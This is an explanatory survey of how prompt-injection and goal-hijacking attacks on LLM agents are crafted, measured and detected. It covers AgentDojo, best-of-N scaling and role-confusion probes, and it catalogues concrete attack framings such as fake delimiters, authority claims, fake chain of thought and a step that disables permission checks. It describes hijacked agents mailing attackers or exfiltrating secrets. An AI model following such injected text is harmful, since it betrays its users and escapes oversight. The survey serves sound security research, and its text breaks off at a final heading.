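# Adversarial prompt crafting against language-model agents: how attack prompts are found and how they are detected

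## Prompt crafting, injection and goal hijacking told apart

Adversarial prompt crafting means writing, testing and revising text to make a language model more likely to take an action that an attacker has chosen. It has become a more important topic in computer security since developers began to build agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools (such as a mail client, a calendar or a payment system), reading the results and choosing the next step. Anyone who can give an agent text to read may be able to influence how it uses those tools. An attack's success depends a good deal on its text, which a person writes by hand or a program finds by search.

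The terms prompt crafting, prompt injection, jailbreak and goal hijacking overlap in ordinary use. They are easier to distinguish once the format of an agent's input is clear.

### What goes into an agent's input

A developer writes a system prompt that sets out the agent's role and lists its tools, and a user adds a request. The agent then works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides into six steps. The agent receives the prompts, fetches documents from a database if it has one, reasons about a plan if it is designed to, and generates a tool call, which names a tool and gives its parameters. The surrounding software executes the call. The result then goes into the agent's memory, and the loop starts again.

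The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Before each step, the software uses a chat template to flatten the whole conversation into that sequence. The template starts each message with a special marker that shows whether it came from the system prompt, the user or a tool. As Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), only these markers distinguish one kind of message from another; the model's architecture does not separate them. A hostile sentence in an email passes through the same attention mechanism (the part of the network that sets how strongly each token influences the others) as the developer's instructions.

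Wang and colleagues sort an agent's inputs by how much they should be trusted. They treat the system prompt and user request as trusted, and tool results as untrusted because they come from an environment the agent does not fully control. Retrieval databases and training data fall somewhere in between. All of these inputs end up in one memory, where untrusted text can be made to look like trusted text.

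### One attack, from draft to action

Hofer and colleagues give a short example in which a user asks an agent who else is invited to a networking event on 26 May. The attacker wants the agent to send an email with a specific subject and text to an address the attacker has chosen.

The attacker starts work before the user has asked anything. Knowing which tools the agent has and how it calls them, the attacker writes text for the calendar entry and tests versions of it against the model, in this case Qwen3-4B, a small model with openly available weights. Hofer and colleagues searched for effective text in two ways. One search used a second language model as the attacker and produced a few fluent sentences that imitated an urgent order from an administrator. The other was guided by the target model's internals. It left the plain request unchanged and surrounded it with fragments that mean nothing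 to a human reader.

The attacker then delivers the text by putting it in the calendar entry, to which they have write access. They control neither the user's request nor the system prompt and have to wait for the agent to fetch the entry as a normal part of its task. When the agent fetches it, the text enters the token sequence inside a tool message.

With both versions, the agent's behaviour then changes, and it announces that it will send the email and sends it. The two texts were very different but reached the agent by the same route and had the same effect, so it helps in practice to have separate terms for how the text is written, how it gets in and what it does.

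| Term | Meaning | In the calendar case |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt crafting | Writing, testing and revising the text | The search for wording that works on Qwen3-4B |
| Injection | The attacker's text once it stands in the model's input | The calendar text after the agent has fetched it |
| Direct injection | An injection typed as user input | Absent |
| Indirect injection | An injection planted in content the agent reads | The entry in the calendar |
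| Target action | The specific tool call or output the attacker wants | The call to the mail tool |
| Goal hijacking | The effect: the agent pursues the attacker's goal in place of the user's or beside it | The agent sends the email |
| Jailbreak | A prompt by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse | Absent: sending an email is an ordinary request |

An attacker can craft a prompt without ever delivering it. An agent can also read an injected prompt and still carry on with its original task, so the number of injections does not measure how many agents were hijacked.

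Jailbreaks differ somewhat from the other categories because they are defined by what the attacker wants to overcome. The attacker is usually the user, who wants content that the developer has prohibited. The action requested in an injection is often harmless in itself, and the harm comes from who is requesting it. Techniques for one can readily be used for the other, though, and both of the searches that Hofer and colleagues ran began as jailbreaking methods.

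### Where the terms come from

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, could be led astray by the very text it had orders to translate: an instruction inside the text displaced the instruction to translate it. A day later the software developer Simon Willison proposed a name for the problem. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, took the term from SQL injection, an old flaw in which a program pastes a user's input into a database command and the input turns out to contain commands of its own. (A Twitter user had already used the phrase "prompt injection" that May.)

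Prompt injection closely parallels SQL injection, except that databases have a good remedy. Parameterised queries pass the command and the data separately, and the database driver handles the quoting. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architecture of the time. One GPT-3 variant already took the instruction and the input in separate fields, but injections in the input field still worked.

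Two months after Willison's post, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) defined goal hijacking as changing a model's goal so that it prints a string of the attacker's choice. The paper also studied prompt leaking, in which the attacker extracts the application's system prompt. On 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, it reported success rates of 58.6% for hijacking and 23.6% for leaking. The models and rates are long out of date, but the experiment shows prompt crafting in its simplest form, which is trial and error with wording. With the attacker's aim held constant, changing one verb raised the hijacking success rate from 35.7% to 43.6%, and adding a run of ten separator characters raised it to 58.6%.

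Other writers soon broadened the definition of goal hijacking. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) defines it as any redirection of the model's original objective towards one the attacker wants. The broader definition suits agents, because a hijacked agent's new goal is usually an action in some other system.

In these 2022 cases the attacker typed the text into the application. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake and colleagues observed that applications had begun to give their models retrieved content and let them call outside services, which allowed an attacker to target users remotely. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. Much of the later research also studies indirect injection. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang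 and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 deal with indirect injection and 17 with direct.

### Why MITRE lists crafting separately

Security teams often describe attacks in the vocabulary of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Each entry is a technique, and MITRE groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's purposes for each step.

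MITRE's *LLM Prompt Crafting* (AML.T0065) describes adversaries using "their acquired knowledge of the target generative AI system" to write prompts that "bypass its defenses and allow malicious instructions to be executed". They may revise a prompt until it works consistently. MITRE files the entry under Resource Development, the tactic in which an attacker creates, buys or steals things for later use, such as accounts and infrastructure. Prompt injection is a separate entry, AML.T0051, under Execution, the tactic in which attacker-controlled code runs on a system.

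The split makes sense because an attacker can write a prompt on a private machine and store it for use against several victims without contacting any of them, whereas an injection requires contact. Neighbouring entries in MITRE's catalogue cover the steps between crafting and injection. "Verify Attack" covers testing the attack through a model's public interface or on an offline copy, which is hard to detect because it takes few queries, or none that the victim could log. "Stage Capabilities" covers putting the material in place, and refers to prompt injections and web services such as GitHub. A defender will therefore seldom see the crafting, and the delivered text is usually the first thing they can inspect.

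MITRE numbers its entries separately, but the boundaries between them are not clear-cut. The definition in MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* begins with an adversary who crafts malicious prompts, so its wording overlaps with that of the prompt crafting entry. The crafting entry is also written on the assumption that there are defences to get around, though an attacker may have to revise a prompt just because the model tends to stick to the user's task. MITRE's jailbreak entry includes changes to a model's weights, which involve no prompt.

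### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a web page includes a polite line asking AI readers to check its facts against other sources. Someone wrote the line to influence a model, and it reaches the agent as the calendar text did, as an instruction inside untrusted content. But a user who wanted a reliable summary loses nothing if the agent complies. The line is not an injection under the definitions above, because nobody is attacking and there is no rival goal. A small change, such as asking for the facts to be checked only on the author's other sites, would make the line start to serve the author at the user's expense. Researchers have found real injections on public websites, so anyone who builds a detector has to decide how to label harmless instructions like this one, and that decision affects the measured false alarm rate.

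A README file is a harder case. It introduces a software project and commonly contains commands to run. If the user has asked the agent to install the project, running those commands is the task. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, because the agent has permission to let what it finds determine what it does. A command that installs a library is therefore not an injection, even though it is phrased as an instruction. A command that an attacker added, and that also uploads the user's passwords, is an indirect injection. An agent that runs it pursues the attacker's goal alongside the user's while still doing its assigned task. The two commands may look alike, but they differ in who wrote them and what they do. Wang and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for mostly using tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full. Such benchmarks make any defence that simply discards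 instructions in retrieved content look better than it is, because the agent doesn't need those instructions to complete the tasks.

Some malicious requests work with almost no crafting. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), the report on a worldwide prompt-hacking competition, uses the term "Simple Instruction Attack" for an attack that adds only a plain hostile instruction. If an agent obeys one, there has been an injection and a hijacking, but the attacker's wording contributed little. *Vocabulary Attack to Hijack Large Language Model Applications* (2024) accounts for this by first checking whether the model gives the wanted response without any manipulation of the prompt. Success beyond that baseline is evidence that the crafting helped. A high success rate without a baseline shows only that the agent is vulnerable.

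Finally, the attacker may be the user. For example, a customer of an online shop might type a message meant to make the shop's service agent grant a refund that its instructions forbid. This is direct injection, but "in place of the user's goal" no longer fits, because the message displaces the developer's goal. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, classifies the same hostile request as an injection if it overrides developer instructions in the prompt, and as a jailbreak if the prompt contains none. That works for a bare chatbot, but an agent nearly always has a system prompt, so almost no attack on an agent would count as a jailbreak under this rule. It seems better to classify a message by what it has to overcome, which can place it in both categories. The refund request is direct injection because it has to overcome the shop's instructions, while a request to the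 same agent for working malware is a jailbreak because it has to overcome the model's trained refusals.

### Access, success rates and AgentDojo

An attacker crafts text to raise the probability of the target action, and the method depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would shift the output. Anyone has this access to a model whose weights are published. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text and read the replies, as with most commercial models. Of the 37 papers in Wang and colleagues' collection, 28 assume black-box access and 9 assume white-box access.

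Separately, attackers differ in how much they know about the situation. Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the exact user task and the state of the environment, down to file names, from one who knows only the general kind of work the agent does, such as handling email. The second attacker needs a universal injection, a single text meant to work across many user tasks and contexts. An attacker who cannot query the target may optimise the text on a different model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer.

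The usual measure of these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the target action. The rate depends on the number of tries. Hofer and colleagues report a separate figure for success within four independent attempts, which matters because a real attacker can plant more than one text. The rate also depends on what counts as success, since a model may output a message saying it sent an email when it never called the mail tool.

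AgentDojo, a benchmark that recurs throughout this literature, settles that point by inspecting the result. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases; Hofer and colleagues report more than 900 combinations. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage, a bank, a travel-booking service and the messaging program Slack. Each test pairs a legitimate user task with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants done. The attack text is inserted into simulated emails, files and other content at placeholders where outsiders' text would naturally appear. The agent then works on the user's task with functioning tools. When it has finished, fixed check functions examine the state of the environment to see, for instance, whether an email was sent or money moved, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

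AgentDojo also includes a control that gives the agent the injection task openly, as though the user had asked for it. If the agent fails even then, it lacks the skill to do the task, and its failure to do it under attack is little evidence that it resists injection. A weak model may have a low attack success rate for this reason.

The benchmark is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four settings and measured success by the environment's state and the record of tool calls. The benchmark's creators acknowledged from the outset that its attacks and defences were relatively simple, that the agents handled only text, and that the tests did not limit an injection's length or format, though a realistic attacker might face such limits. A low success rate for the 2024 attacks is therefore weak evidence of how an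 agent would fare against an attacker who crafts new text for it.

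## What it means to raise the probability of an action

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. An attacker who writes new text for an agent is trying to shift those probabilities. Hofer and colleagues write the aim as a maximisation problem:

choose x_adv to maximise P(y* | C(x_fixed, x_adv))

Here x_adv is the text the attacker controls, and x_fixed is the rest of the input, including the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions. The function C puts the attacker's text where the agent will read it, such as the body of a calendar entry. The target output y* is one specific sequence of tokens, and the expression is the probability that the model produces it after reading the combined input.

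A model generates y* one token at a time, so its probability is a product with one factor per token. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a target of three tokens, with every term also conditional on the input:

log P(y*) = log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + log P(y₃ | y₁, y₂)

Suppose the target is "I will send", and the attacker compares two drafts of the injection. The numbers here are invented.

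| Token | First draft | Log | Second draft | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| "will" | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| "send" | 0.1 | −2.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| All three | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.27 | −1.3 |

The second draft makes the sentence 27 times as likely. The least likely token contributes the largest share of the gain, just under half on the log scale. Raising a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the sentence's probability by five, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by only 1.8. Search programs usually minimize the negative of the log-probability, called the loss.

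The probability of the action is the total probability of every output that leads to it, not just the probability of y*. For example, an agent could send the same email after writing "Sure, doing that now" or without announcing it. In practice, nobody can add up the probabilities of all these outputs.

### One text for many tasks

For a universal injection, Hofer and colleagues define the objective over a set of k test cases, each with its own fixed text and target:

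choose x_adv to maximise the sum, over cases i = 1 to k, of P(target i | C(fixed text i, x_adv))

The gradient-guided program minimises the average loss across cases, which is slightly different from maximising the sum of the probabilities. Suppose that, across two cases, text A reaches its targets with probabilities 0.9 and 0.01, and text B with 0.4 and 0.4. A has the higher sum, at 0.91 against 0.80, but B has the lower average loss, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability and is therefore large for A's second case. B is probably more useful to an attacker who cannot predict what the user will ask.

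Hofer and colleagues point out that the agent's input already contains the tool names, the calling format and much of the relevant data. The injection only has to get the model to use them, so the same text can work across a mail client and a bank.

### Sentences of agreement in place of tool calls

The tool call itself is a poor target y* for search, though it is the obvious choice. If a call takes 40 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the whole call has a probability of about 1.5%, compared with 43% for an eight-token sentence with the same probability per token. The call is also written in JSON, a data format full of brackets and quotation marks, and one misplaced bracket can make it unusable.

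Hofer and colleagues therefore optimised injections for a short statement in which the agent agrees to do what the attacker wants, instead of for the exact tool call. A language model wrote this statement from the attacker's goal. Once the agent has written the statement, it becomes part of the agent's own input and makes the matching tool call a natural continuation. In a reduced test on Qwen3-4B, the agent carried out the action in about 13% of cases when injections were optimised for the statement, against about 5% when they were optimised for the exact call. The rates were much closer when success in any of four attempts counted, at roughly 35% and 30%. Optimising for the statement seems to have made attacks more reliable without making them work on many more tasks.

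An attack prompt can score high on the stand-in without getting the agent to complete the action. The agent may agree and then stop, call the tool with the wrong address, or complete only the first of three necessary steps. Hofer and colleagues' other search had no access to token probabilities, so it used a second language model to score the agent's first response for intent and partial progress. Of the attacks that this judge counted as successes, only 52% on Qwen3-4B and 29% on GPT-5 passed AgentDojo's checks of what had actually changed. GPT-5 in particular tended to ask for more details, even when the injection told it not to. All of the judge's errors were false positives, so any success rate based on what an agent says it will do is likely to be too high.

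### Twenty tries at five per cent

An injection with a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5% per try, that chance is about 64% after 20 tries and 90% after 45. A rate of 5% is realistic. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found rates between 0.5% and 8.5% on 13 models in a public competition with more than 271,000 attempts.

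Putting a benchmark's average straight into the formula would be a mistake, though, because very different sets of tasks can have the same average of 5%.

| What lies behind the 5% average | 1 try | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| Half succeed 10% of the time, half never | 5% | 44% | 50% |
| One task in twenty always succeeds, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

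The tries on any single task are independent in all three rows. The results differ because the success rate per try varies more between tasks in some rows than in others. For a given average success rate, more variation always means fewer tasks broken after many tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the formula for individual prompts on real jailbreaking data and found that the average over prompts rose much more slowly.

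The tries may also not be independent. If the software always picks the most likely token, the same input should give the same output every time, so repeating it adds no information. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a success rate over many samples is meaningful only if the samples are different attempts, which requires randomness in the attack text, the target or its defence.

When the model's output is somewhat random, an attacker may lose little by resending the same prompt instead of varying it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) injected a harmless tool call into a summarising task for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that the outcomes of repeated tries were close to independent. The estimated chance of at least one success in ten tries was 99.6% with varied prompts and 93.6% with the same prompt each time. The sample was small, and the model followed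 the injection far more readily than a current commercial agent would, so the comparison between the two methods is more informative than the rates themselves.

Real attackers are also limited in how many separate tries they get. An indirect injection counts as a try only when the agent reads it, and ten texts planted in one inbox may all reach the model in a single context, which is closer to one complicated try than to ten. A defender who notices one attempt can also block later ones.

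### Best-of-N and the shape of the curve

The best-known demonstration of repeated tries is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which took 159 harmful requests, made small random changes to the characters, such as different capitals, and sampled again until the model gave a harmful answer or reached the limit on attempts. With a limit of 10,000 variations per request, the success rate was 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking Sonnet once in plain wording worked 0.6% of the time. Both models have long since been superseded, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

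Over 500 tries on Sonnet, varying the request reached a 68% success rate, about three and a half times the rate for repeating it unchanged. On GPT-4o the ratio was 22. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful variation again, it worked only about 20% of the time. The search had often found a text that made a harmful answer possible, and the model's random sampling had then happened to produce one. Attackers who save a successful text for later use, and researchers who report its first result, should expect it to succeed less often when it is sent again.

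Hughes and colleagues also found that the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power law, a·N⁻ᵇ, where N is the number of tries. With data from 1,000 tries, they could predict the success rate at up to 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

A power law is puzzling here because the formula for a single prompt predicts a much faster, exponential fall in failures. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the slower fall to the hardest prompts. Easy prompts succeed within a few tries, and the average then depends on prompts with tiny success rates. If there are enough of these, in the right proportions, the many exponential curves add up to a power law. This explanation also fits Llama 3 8B, which did not follow the power law. Every prompt succeeded on that model within the budget, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the fall in average failures.

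*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a forecast on the same idea. It assumes that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests on which the attack has not succeeded after N tries is then the same share after a smaller number n, multiplied by (n/N)ᵃ. The exponent a is small when many requests are very hard to break. Suppose the attack has succeeded on 30% of requests after 100 tries. The forecast for 1,000 tries is about 72% if a is 0.4, but 44% if a is 0.1. In tests on real attacks, forecasts from 100 tries differed from the measured rate at 1,000 by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random character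 changes did worse than another attack on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

Researchers still disagree about how attack success grows over very large numbers of attempts. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a crossover from slow polynomial growth to exponential growth when an adversarial prompt is present. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes this. In his data the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows, so there is no clean power law. He also argues that a limited set of test prompts would produce the crossover anyway, because once only the few hardest remain, the average follows their exponential curves. He tested up to 10,000 attempts per prompt, but on open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the text. His model of attack success also leaves out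 attacks that revise the text after each failure, which a serious attacker would use. All of this work measures harmful answers from chat models, so it is a poor basis for predicting specific success rates against agents. It is still a good reason to report those rates task by task and for several numbers of attempts.

### Can a long enough prompt produce any behaviour?

The claim that a suitable prompt must always exist is stronger than the advice to keep trying. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) is often cited for the result that if a model has any non-zero probability of a behaviour, a long enough prompt can make that behaviour likely. The paper's abstract contains nearly the same statement, but the theorem requires additional premises.

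1. The model's distribution over text is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.
2. The weight α of the bad part is above zero, however small.
3. The two parts stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad part, each new sentence is on average more probable under the bad part than under the good one, by at least a margin β in log-probability, however long the text already is.
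4. The bad part behaves badly after any prompt. On a scale from −1 to +1, its expected score is never above some negative value γ.

In this argument, the prompt then serves as evidence about which part is generating the text. Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds of that part by roughly e^β. These odds grow exponentially with the prompt's length, so a short prompt can make up for a very small α. A prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences is enough to bring the model's expected score within ε of γ.

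Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments on Llama models that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. If log 1/α is 20 and β is 10, the bad part starts with a weight of about one in 485 million. Two typical sentences make the odds even, and a third makes them about 22,000 to 1. When ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough.

The result depends heavily on the third premise. If an agent makes a certain tool call in 1% of runs regardless of what it has read, no prompt can raise that probability, because no text favours one part over the other. Summarising what Wolf and colleagues proved as "non-zero probability" therefore leaves out a premise the proof needs.

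Their experiment supports the mechanism indirectly. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so as a stand-in they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show an unwanted attitude. They then sampled sentences from the copy and fed them to the original, which shifted towards the copy's behaviour after roughly three sentences, about as many as the theory predicted.

The premises fit tool-using agents less well. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence as good or bad in itself, but an injected tool call is usually harmful because of who asked for it. One could try to repair the argument by defining the model's two parts by whose instructions they follow. However, the experiments by Wolf and colleagues used attitudes such as opposition to immigration, and it is an open question whether a model splits this way with a steady margin β.

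A second theorem shows that when a protective prompt precedes the attack text, the length guaranteed to suffice grows in proportion to the length of that prompt. A third shows that in a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also increase this length. Agents usually have long system prompts and produce several ordinary steps, so an attack of the guaranteed length may not fit in a calendar entry with room for only a few lines. A shorter text may work, since these lengths are upper bounds, but the theorems don't guarantee it. They also cover only the model's next sentence, and many target actions take several calls.

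Finally, the theorem applies only to the model, not to the software around it. If the agent has no mail tool, or a separate program blocks email to unknown recipients, the probability that the agent emails an unknown recipient is zero whatever the model writes. Defenders can still learn from the theorem that training a model to make a behaviour rare does not guarantee that hostile text cannot bring it back.

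### Prompts as control inputs

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) approaches the question through control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with an input signal. The system is the language model, its state is the text so far, and the control input is a string of k tokens that someone can choose freely. An output is reachable from a given text if some choice of those tokens makes the model produce it.

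Their theorem gives a condition under which a single self-attention layer cannot produce a given output. It splits the layer's output into a contribution from the fixed text and one from the control tokens. If the fixed text's contribution is too far from the target, the control tokens cannot make up the difference. They can make up at most kγ, where γ now stands for an amount per token that depends on the fixed text and the layer's weights, so adding control tokens shrinks the set of unreachable outputs. The formula for γ divides by a sum with one positive term for each fixed token, so, other things being equal, each control token has less influence when the fixed text is longer. That would favour the defender of an agent with a long context. But the theorem does not extend to a real model, which stacks dozens of such layers with other operations between them.

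To find reachable outputs experimentally, Bhargava and colleagues took short passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens that, placed in front of a passage, would make a chosen token the most likely continuation. On Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, they could reach the token that actually came next more than 97% of the time, and the 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. When they picked targets evenly from the whole range of likelihoods, the rate on Falcon-7b fell to 46%. Some of the least likely tokens needed four control tokens or fewer, so a low initial probability was a poor guide to how hard a token was to reach. All these rates are lower bounds, because a token may be reachable even when the search fails.

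Almost none of the conditions in these tests hold for an agent. The target was a single token, while a tool call may need dozens, and one injection has to make all of them likely in sequence. The control text came first, whereas an indirect injection arrives after the system prompt and the user's request. The passages in the main test were 8 to 32 tokens long, far shorter than an agent's usual input. The definition applies to a model that always takes its most likely token, so it doesn't measure how often an output would appear under random sampling. Bhargava and colleagues leave longer outputs and models with tools to future work.

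Their result still weakens the common assumption that an attacker would struggle to cause a call the agent almost never makes in normal use. That assumption failed for single tokens in 2023 models. Whether it fails for whole tool calls depends on what attackers can find with a realistic amount of effort, and neither theory estimates how much effort the search takes.

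## Prompts written by hand, in tests and on the live web

The simplest way to find an attack prompt is to write one, try it and change the wording. An attacker needs no special software or access to the model's weights. The method is older than agents but still works. In a large recent competition on indirect injection, contestants working through a web page successfully attacked all 13 models.

### Four false claims

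Many hand-written injections rely on a false claim about what the agent is reading or how much of its task it has finished. These claims fall roughly into four types.

An attacker can pretend that the untrusted data has ended by imitating the marker that normally closes a tool result, then continuing in what appears to be a new message. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), a catalogue of real injections compiled by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, includes a scam advertisement that did this with JSON. Its hidden text closed the record that an AI advert reviewer would be reading and added a new field marking the advert as approved. Software can strip a model's genuine markers out of a web page before the model reads it, but imitations in ordinary characters are harder to remove because there are so many ways to write them.

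An attacker can claim higher authority without knowing the input's format, by presenting the text as a notice from an administrator, a security update or a compliance rule. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a competition in which one successful template was a formal document that announced a new operating protocol and declared earlier guidelines void. Close variants worked in eight scenarios and on five models. Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the wording techniques in its data as social engineering, a broad category that includes authority claims, urgency and role-play.

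The attacker may instead make the user's task appear finished, for example by writing a fake answer to the user followed by a fake new request. The scam advertisement did this more simply. It stated that a compliance team had already validated the advert, which left the reviewing software with nothing to do except approve it.

Finally, the attacker can present the target action as a prerequisite of the user's task, such as a check, a login or a set-up step. One competition entry told a coding agent to start a tool with a setting that would supposedly create a restricted workspace but actually turned off the tool's permission checks. With this type of prompt, the agent can still finish the user's task as expected. This type also most resembles legitimate instructions, such as the installation commands in a README file.

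Attackers often combine these claims. The competition's organisers used language models to sort the entries into 27 strategies and found about four per attempt. Some entries relied on claims outside the four types. In the most reusable template, attackers told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, and 63 nearly identical versions worked across 21 scenarios and nine models.

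No strategy was much better than the rest. Fake chain of thought, text that imitates the model's own reasoning, had the highest success rate at 4.3%. Instructions to switch off critical thinking succeeded 4.1% of the time, and promises of reward or punishment 4.0%. The rate across all attempts was 3.2%. One contestant could submit hundreds of attempts in the same style, so differences this small are poor evidence about which wording is best.

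### Hiding the text from people

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) collected 15,387 injections from web pages and server responses. About 70% were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (technical information that a server sends ahead of the page). Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, but only 236 of these were visible when the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026. Page authors had hidden 2,703, most often by making the text almost the same colour as the background, and most of the others had disappeared since the original crawl.

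Unit 42 found far more prompts in visible plain text, which accounted for 37.8% of the delivery methods in its data. The two collections come from different sources, and neither is a random sample of attacks.

Hiding the text protects it from people who might delete it or warn others. There is no obvious reason why hiding it would make a model more likely to follow it, and it may make the model less likely to. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of their injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats.

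| Format given to the model | Model followed the injection | Model returned an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text extracted from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Their explanation is that the markup shows the model that the text is hidden, while in plain text the injection looks like any other sentence. This is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the markup. The HTML and full responses were often too long for the smaller models, and a model that produces no summary can't follow an injection either. Any header injections in the sample would also have been missing from every format except the full response. A cleaner experiment would test the same sentence on the same page, once visible and once hidden.

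Attackers also disguise the text of their prompts. Unit 42 lists invisible characters inside words, lookalike letters from other alphabets, commands split across several page elements, and encoded text. These tricks work against filters that search for fixed phrases, but they can only make a command harder for the model to follow, because the model has to reconstruct it first.

### Why the wording matters

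An agent's software marks the source of every message, yet a sentence in a web page can still steer the agent as though the user had typed it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this happens because the role a model internally assigns to a text depends more on the text's style than on its marker, so text that resembles a user's message gets a user's authority.

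To measure this, Ye and colleagues built role probes. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five sets of markers in turn: system, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's reply and tool output. They fed every version to a model, recorded its internal activations, and trained a linear classifier to tell from them which markers surrounded the text. The passages were identical in all five versions, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. Given new text, it produces a probability for each role, and they call the probability of the user role "Userness".

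They then applied the probes to text whose style did not match its marker. Using four open models and 200 real conversations, they put users' messages inside tool markers. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, though it should have fallen to about zero if the markers determined how the models represented the text internally.

For the test on agents, Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates around one fixed instruction to send a secret file to an outside server. Some templates stated that the text came from the user. Others used fake message headers in the style of other models, or varied the formatting, separators and stated roles. The researchers placed the templates in randomly chosen web pages and asked an agent to summarise each page. They measured Userness on the fixed instruction alone.

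Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between. Only 24% of the templates named the user as the source, but those templates made up the entire top 5% by Userness.

Because the order never changed, this is good evidence that the framing around an order can decide whether an agent obeys it. It is weaker evidence that Userness is the cause, because Ye and colleagues changed the templates and measured Userness, but did not change Userness inside the model while keeping the text the same. A template that raises Userness might also draw more attention to the order, and that attention could be why the agent obeys. Userness still predicted success among templates that all named the user, and also after controlling for the role each template declared, which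 makes a simple coincidence less likely. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the probes to two other open models and found that the score detected successful injections better than failed ones.

Ye and colleagues ran a related experiment in which they added fake reasoning to the injection. A language model wrote this reasoning in the style of the target model's own chain of thought to justify the attacker's order. The target was an agent with access to a command line and a file of secrets. Without the fake reasoning, the order worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, where it worked 26% of the time. With the fake reasoning, the rates were between 56% and 70%.

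The quality of the argument made little difference. In a parallel test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Style mattered much more, since success fell from 61% to 10% when another model rephrased the fake reasoning to keep the argument but remove the target's typical phrasing.

These findings come from agent tests with one kind of order and one kind of task, and from probes that Ye and colleagues ran only on models of about 20 to 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues leave open whether other families of injection work in the same way. The prerequisite type may well be an exception. An agent that reads installation steps in a README has good reason to follow them even as tool output, so an attacker who adds a step there doesn't need to sound like the user.

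### A contest with 464 entrants

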